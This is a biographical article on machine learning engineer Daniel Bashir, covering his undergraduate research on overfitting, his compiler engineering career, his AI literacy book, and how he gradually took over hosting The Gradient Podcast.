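# Daniel Bashir: engineering career and path to hosting The Gradient Podcast

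## Education, research and engineering work

Daniel Bashir is a machine learning engineer who edits The Gradient and hosts its podcast. The Gradient is a non-profit, volunteer-run publication about AI that students and researchers at the Stanford AI Lab founded in 2017. Most public information about the rest of his career comes from his LinkedIn profile, his website and a short biography on The Gradient's site. A news item from his college and the research he published with others there also document his student years, but almost all the information about his later jobs comes from his own account.

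### Harvey Mudd College

Bashir studied at Harvey Mudd College, a small science and engineering college in Claremont, California. According to his LinkedIn profile, as reproduced on a third-party site of profile cards, he graduated in 2020 with a joint major in computer science and mathematics. Harvey Mudd's *CRA Recognizes Student Researchers* confirms the major and class year, listing him as "Daniel Bashir '20", but it was written before the end of his degree and so doesn't show that he graduated.

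That news item was prompted by the Computing Research Association (CRA) awards, which each year recognize undergraduates at North American colleges and universities who show unusual promise in computing research. In the 2020 awards, announced in December of Bashir's final year, the CRA named one Harvey Mudd student, Ivy Liu, a finalist and gave Bashir an honorable mention.

Bashir had done other research and engineering work before the research that earned it. His profile lists a summer in 2016 as a research assistant at Banner University Medical Center in the Phoenix area, then a software engineering job at BigNerve in Claremont from August 2017 to February 2018. He spent 2018 in the college's Music Information Retrieval Lab. Music information retrieval uses computers to extract things like melody or genre from recordings, and Bashir describes his work there as a mix of deep learning and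 signal processing.

Bashir began theoretical work in January 2019 by joining the AMISTAD Lab, the research group of computer science professor George Montañez. Bashir told Harvey Mudd College that the interest came from a class Montañez taught on machine learning, information theory and search. The group wanted to measure overfitting and underfitting. A model overfits when it learns quirks of its training examples and so does worse on new data than on the training data. It underfits when it learns too little from those examples to capture the real pattern. Bashir said that practitioners already had plenty of general advice on spotting and fixing both problems, but that a measure for a particular algorithm on a particular dataset would let them work in a more principled way.

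### Research on overfitting

The main result of that work is a proof by Bashir, Montañez and colleagues (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Overfitting and Underfitting*, that whether an algorithm will overfit a dataset is undecidable, meaning no single computer program can answer the question correctly in every case. Bashir is the first of the paper's five authors.

The proof relies on the halting problem, the undecidable question of whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. If someone had a perfect overfitting detector, they could use it to find out whether any program M stops by building a special learning algorithm. The algorithm starts with a model that gives the worst possible answer on every training example and guesses at random on everything else. This model does better on new data than on its training data, so it does not overfit. The algorithm then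 runs M. If M stops, the algorithm replaces the model with a look-up table of the training examples that still guesses on everything else. Training error falls to zero while error on new data stays above zero, so the algorithm overfits. If M runs forever, the replacement never happens. The algorithm therefore overfits exactly when M stops, and the detector would solve the halting problem. Since no program can do that, the detector cannot exist.

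This leaves room for imperfect detectors, and for perfect ones that cover only some algorithms. The construction needs a learner with enough memory for a dataset of any size, and Bashir and colleagues took the hint: they went on to compare how much a learner absorbs with how much there is to learn. Write D for the training data and G for the model that comes out of training. The mutual information I(G;D) is the number of bits that the model carries about the data. The complexity C of a dataset is the smaller of two lengths. One is the number of bits it takes to write out every example uncompressed. The other is the length of the shortest program that gives the right label for every example, plus the description of the machine that runs it. An algorithm overfits if

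I(G;D) > E(C),

where E(C) is the average complexity of the datasets that the source of the data produces. The difference is the degree of overfitting, in bits. Underfitting is the reverse: after a given number of training steps, the most information the algorithm could have absorbed is still less than E(C).

Suppose there are eight examples, each made of three random bits, and the label is the first bit. A learner that stores the whole list takes in 8 × 3 = 24 bits, since the labels only repeat bits already in the list. Suppose also that the rule "answer with the first bit" needs 10 bits for the machine and program together, whichever eight examples turn up. This is less than the 32 bits needed to write out the examples with their labels, so the complexity is 10 bits and the learner overfits by 24 − 10 = 14 bits.

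This new definition can disagree with the ordinary one, which compares errors and is used in the undecidability proof. If the learner in the example kept its list but also applied the first-bit rule, it would make no mistakes on new data but would still count as overfitting by 14 bits. The new definition is also hard to apply in practice, because no general method can compute the length of the shortest program.

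The other side of the comparison is easier to estimate, and Bashir had already worked on it in *The Labeling Distribution Matrix (LDM)* (2020), on which he was the third of seven authors and Pedro Sandoval Segura was the first. The method trains an algorithm on many datasets from the same source. Each run yields a column of the probabilities that the algorithm gives to its possible models. Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are. The estimate of I(G;D) is the entropy of the average column minus the average entropy of the separate columns. It is zero if every dataset produces the same column, which means the algorithm has learned nothing from the data, and large if each dataset leads the algorithm to give a high probability to a different model.

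Sehra, Flores and Montañez (2021) wrote the sequel, *Undecidability of Underfitting in Learning Algorithms*, without Bashir. They used the 2020 definitions to prove that no program can tell in every case whether an algorithm will keep underfitting however long it trains, which settled a question the earlier paper had left open. They cite the matrix paper as from a conference in Malta in February 2020, and the overfitting paper as from the Australasian Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence that same year.

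### Engineering jobs

After college Bashir moved from proofs to software for AI chips. His biography at The Gradient lists his occupation as "Machine Learning Compiler Engineer". A machine learning compiler translates a machine learning model into instructions that run efficiently on a particular chip. People usually write a model in a general framework such as PyTorch, as a long series of operations on tables of numbers, without specifying how a chip should carry them out. The compiler fills in those details. It merges neighbouring operations so that intermediate results don't have to be written to memory and read back, and it decides which numbers to keep in the chip's small, fast memory as the model runs. When a model is too large for one chip, the compiler may also have to divide the work among several. Engineers in this field write the software for these steps and find out why a model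 runs slowly or gives different answers after compilation.

The technical notes on Bashir's personal website include one on Alpa, a system that works out how to split the training of a large model across many processors. Another covers reductions (operations, such as a sum, that turn many values into one) in the polyhedral model, which describes a program's loops geometrically so that a compiler can safely reorder them. A third is about distributed compilation, in which many machines share the work of building a large piece of software.

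The employers and dates here come only from Bashir's profile. In September 2021 he joined SambaNova Systems in Palo Alto, a company that designs its own AI chips, as a machine learning engineer. He left in November 2022 for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, where he was a deep learning compiler engineer in Cupertino until March 2025. The profile's summary also mentions software and machine learning work at Annapurna Labs, the part of AWS that designs chips. Chip designers need compilers so that customers can run existing models on a new chip without rewriting them by hand.

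According to the profile, Bashir became a machine learning engineer at OpenAI in San Francisco in March 2025. The profile lists the job as current but does not describe the work, and the new title does not mention compilers. The copy is undated, so it shows only that he held the post at some point from March 2025 onwards. The profile's summary is older, since it still names AWS as his present employer. The Gradient's biography is also undated. Its job title matches the AWS post almost word for word, so it most likely describes the years from 2022 to 2025 and is poor evidence for what Bashir does now.

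Bashir's earlier work at Amazon is harder to date. In the summary, he mentions engineering on the automated machine learning team of SageMaker, the AWS service for building and training models, and applied science with Amazon's Personalization team, but gives no dates for either. He wrote the summary while at AWS but also listed "Amazon/AWS" among his former employers, which suggests he had worked there at least once before. He may have done so in the year or more between his graduation and his start at SambaNova, when the profile shows no dated engineering job. The earlier work could equally have been student internships.

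Bashir was also a venture fellow at Clear Ventures, a venture capital firm in Palo Alto, from April 2022 to April 2023. The fellowship overlapped first with his job at SambaNova and then with his job at AWS.

### A book under two titles

According to The Gradient, Bashir wrote the book "Towards Machine Literacy" in 2021 as an accessible introduction to issues in AI ethics and governance. Booksellers carry a book of his under another title, *AI Literacy: Understanding Shifts in our Digital Ecosystem*. New Degree Press published it in 2022, and the bookseller Booktopia dates the paperback to 28 January.

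These are very probably the same book. A manuscript from 2021 would naturally be published in January 2022, and the title seems to have been unsettled before then. Tesseract Academy, introducing an interview with Bashir about AI ethics and bias, called his "upcoming book" *Towards Machine Learning Literacy*, a third variant, and asked readers to support his Indiegogo crowdfunding campaign. The subject matches too. There is no statement from Bashir or the publisher that the title changed, so the identification remains an inference, though a fairly safe one.

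According to the publisher's description, Bashir's *AI Literacy* is about "understanding the abilities and limitations of AI systems" and is intended for the general public, technologists and policymakers. The book has an introduction, twenty chapters and a conclusion. It starts with the history of technology and rights, then covers public literacy and the rule of law. The chapter called "How Does it Work" does not come until chapter thirteen. Separate later chapters cover AI literacy for students, technologists and policymakers, and the last two present case studies in algorithmic governance and AI governance.

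## The Gradient and the move to hosting its podcast

Bashir is best known publicly for The Gradient's podcast, but he neither founded the publication nor started the show. He took over as host from Andrey Kurenkov, one of The Gradient's co-founders, over the course of 2022. The podcast's feed, the file that lists each episode's title, date, description and posting account for listening apps, shows the change almost week by week. A copy of the feed from 11 May 2026 goes back to the first episode in June 2021.

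### The publication

The Gradient aims to make it easier for anyone to learn about AI and to help people in the field discuss it with each other. It started mainly as an online magazine of overviews and opinion pieces by people who work in AI, and outside writers can still pitch articles to the editors. In a 2019 open letter in the magazine, Hugh Zhang, another co-founder, asked OpenAI to open-source its language model. The podcast started more than three years after the magazine. The Gradient also publishes a newsletter called the Update and runs Sigmoid Social, a server on Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers.

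The undated page describing this lists an editorial board of nine, including Zhang, Kurenkov and Bashir. All nine also worked or studied elsewhere. Zhang was a graduate student at Harvard, and Kurenkov was a PhD student working on robots at the Stanford Vision and Learning Lab. Other members included a data scientist at Etsy and a high school student. The page also names fourteen former editors, so the unpaid editors have changed fairly often.

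The Gradient takes in some money. It offers paid subscriptions through Substack, which carries its newsletter and podcast, and a May 2024 interview included an advertisement for a conference, according to Bashir's episode notes on Apple Podcasts.

### Bashir's roles

According to The Gradient, Bashir "hosts, records, and produces" the podcast, runs the Update newsletter, and sits on the editorial board. His biography there gives no joining date. The earliest dated record of him there is a podcast episode published from his account on 3 September 2021, so he was working on the publication by the month he started at SambaNova, according to his profile. He could have joined before then. The first episode, three months earlier, featured "our lead editors", but its description does not name them.

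There is less evidence about the newsletter. In his notes to an episode of 2 March 2023, Bashir linked to "Update 43" for its coverage of a recent machine learning paper. The newsletter therefore had at least 43 numbered issues by then and covered some new research. It is unclear how much of it Bashir wrote himself, since "runs" could mean writing, editing or both.

### The podcast under Kurenkov

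The show began on 1 June 2021 with a 22-minute episode in which the lead editors looked back at how The Gradient started. The first four interviews appeared under the publication's shared account. Starting on 5 August 2021, Kurenkov posted most episodes from his own account.

The descriptions from this period usually open with "we interview" or "we talk to" and leave out the interviewer's name. Only two of the first 23 name a host, and both name Kurenkov (episodes 16 and 17, November 2021). For the rest, the posting account is the best clue to who hosted, but it isn't proof. Kurenkov posted episode 35 on 22 July 2022, for example, but a guest host, Sharon Zhou, did the interview.

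Such mismatches are rare, though. Thirty-six descriptions through episode 57 name the interviewer, and in 35 of them the same person posted the episode. It is therefore reasonable to treat Kurenkov as the host of most of the unsigned episodes he posted, though a few of these attributions could be wrong.

Episode 9, with the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, is the hardest of these cases. Bashir posted it on 3 September 2021. According to its description, Hubinger "joined me", but "me" is not identified. If the usual pattern holds, "me" is Bashir and this was his first interview for the show. But the description contains reused text, since it opens by announcing Yannic Kilcher, the previous episode's guest. The "me" could also have been copied from elsewhere, so it adds little to the evidence from the account that posted the episode. If Bashir did host the episode, it was a one-off, as Kurenkov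 posted the next fourteen (episodes 10 to 23).

### Two hosts, then one

By early 2022 the podcast had slowed down. Kurenkov posted four episodes between January and late March, the last after a seven-week gap. The next episode, number 24, came out five weeks later, on 28 April 2022. It was an interview with the Microsoft researcher Greg Yang, and its description is the first to name Bashir as the interviewer.

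Episodes came out more often as soon as two people were working on the podcast. It released nine interviews in the nine weeks to 30 June, six from Bashir and three from Kurenkov. They continued to share the work through the summer, mostly alternating in July and August. The table counts the episodes in each period by the account that posted them.

| Period | Episodes | The Gradient's account | Kurenkov | Bashir |
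|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June to 31 December 2021 | 19 | 5 | 13 | 1 |
| 1 January to 27 April 2022 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 28 April to 7 September 2022 | 17 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| 8 September to 31 December 2022 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| 1 January to 25 May 2023 | 21 | 0 | 2 | 19 |

Kurenkov's eight episodes in the third row include the one Zhou hosted, and Bashir's nineteen in the last row include one he posted jointly with his guest.

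The clearest change came in September 2022. Kurenkov posted an episode on 1 September, and every episode from 8 September to the end of the year was Bashir's. The outline for the 8 September episode mentions Bashir's new outro with music. That episode is numbered 41, the same as Kurenkov's a week earlier, which may mean that the two were preparing their episodes separately. It may equally have been a mistake, since Bashir then numbered two of his own episodes in a row 42.

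The Gradient did not announce a change of host in its episode descriptions in 2022 or the first five months of 2023. Episode 54, released on 5 January 2023, was an interview that Kurenkov had recorded two months earlier. Its description included the line "Andrey should be getting back to putting out some episodes next year". The wording suggests that someone wrote it in 2022 and meant 2023, so The Gradient still expected Kurenkov to return as a host at that point.

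He posted one more interview, episode 57, on 26 January 2023, and no later episode by him is known. He had recorded that interview eight months earlier, around May 2022, when he and Bashir were still sharing the show. Both of his January 2023 episodes were older recordings, so his last known recording is the one from about November 2022.

Bashir most likely became the sole host gradually, without a set date, as Kurenkov recorded less. Kurenkov had other commitments besides his PhD. He co-hosted another podcast, Let's Talk AI, and he founded and mainly runs Skynet Today, which publishes the weekly news summary Last Week in AI. But neither he nor Bashir gives a reason for the change in the episode notes, and there is no known interview or post in which Bashir explains how he came to host the show.

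### Bashir as sole host

The podcast released an episode every Thursday from 5 January to 25 May 2023, and Bashir was the interviewer in 19 of the 21. Those 19 interviews total about 29 hours and average 91 minutes, compared with an average of 62 minutes for the 18 interviews of 2021. The longest lasts almost two and a half hours. According to his profile, he was working at AWS throughout this period.

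Recording well ahead must have helped him keep the schedule. According to its outline, the episode from 27 April 2023 was recorded on Pi Day, 14 March, more than six weeks earlier. He was also still adjusting the format, and was trying a new kind of introduction in the 9 March 2023 episode, according to its outline.

Bashir was still the interviewer for episode 96 in the autumn of 2023 and for episodes 111 and 112 in February 2024. By May 2024, the show's Apple Podcasts page described it as "Hosted, recorded, researched, and produced by Daniel Bashir." His biography at The Gradient doesn't mention research for the podcast. The episode notes give the research credit some support, since several list the guest's papers under headings such as "Papers read/discussed".

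The wording of the episode descriptions changed along with the host. In 2021 they used "we" for the interviewers, and from April 2022 they used "Daniel Bashir speaks to". In the spring of 2024, starting with episode 121, Bashir switched to "I spoke with". He also asked listeners to "reach me", where earlier notes had invited them to send suggestions to "us". The show still belonged to The Gradient and used the editors' contact address, but by then Bashir presented it as his own work.

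### Output and present state

The podcast released 19 episodes in 2021 and 35 in 2022. Going by the episode numbers, it released about 52 in 2023, or one a week, and about 39 in 2024. The last episode of 2023 was number 104, a review of the year, and the next came out on 4 January 2024. The last episode of 2024 was number 142. The estimates count 2023 from number 54 and allow for two numbers that were each used twice, 72 in 2023 and 122 in 2024.

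Neither estimate is exact, because the numbering has gaps (there is no episode 39, for example) and repeats. But the errors are small. Apple Podcasts listed 123 episodes of The Gradient at the beginning of May 2024, when the numbering had reached 121 or 122.

Bashir's pace slowed during 2024, which the yearly figure doesn't show. He released roughly one episode a week until May, when he reached the second of two episodes numbered 122. The next twenty, ending with number 142, took about seven months, an average of a week and a half or more per episode.

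Episode 143, the only one released in 2025, appeared on 26 November, eleven months after the previous episode. Bashir moved to OpenAI during this gap, in March 2025 according to his profile. The new job may well have left him less time, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since the slowdown began in mid-2024 and no episodes appeared in January or February 2025.

Episode 144, released on 22 January 2026, was a review of AI in 2025 with the investor Nathan Benaich, who had joined Bashir for three earlier yearly round-ups. In the notes, Bashir thanked the listeners who had "stuck around", told them where to find updates on new episodes and asked for guest suggestions, so he seems to have meant to continue. By 11 May 2026 he had released no further episodes. The feed still listed him as its author and owner, with no notice that the podcast had ended or that anyone else was taking over.
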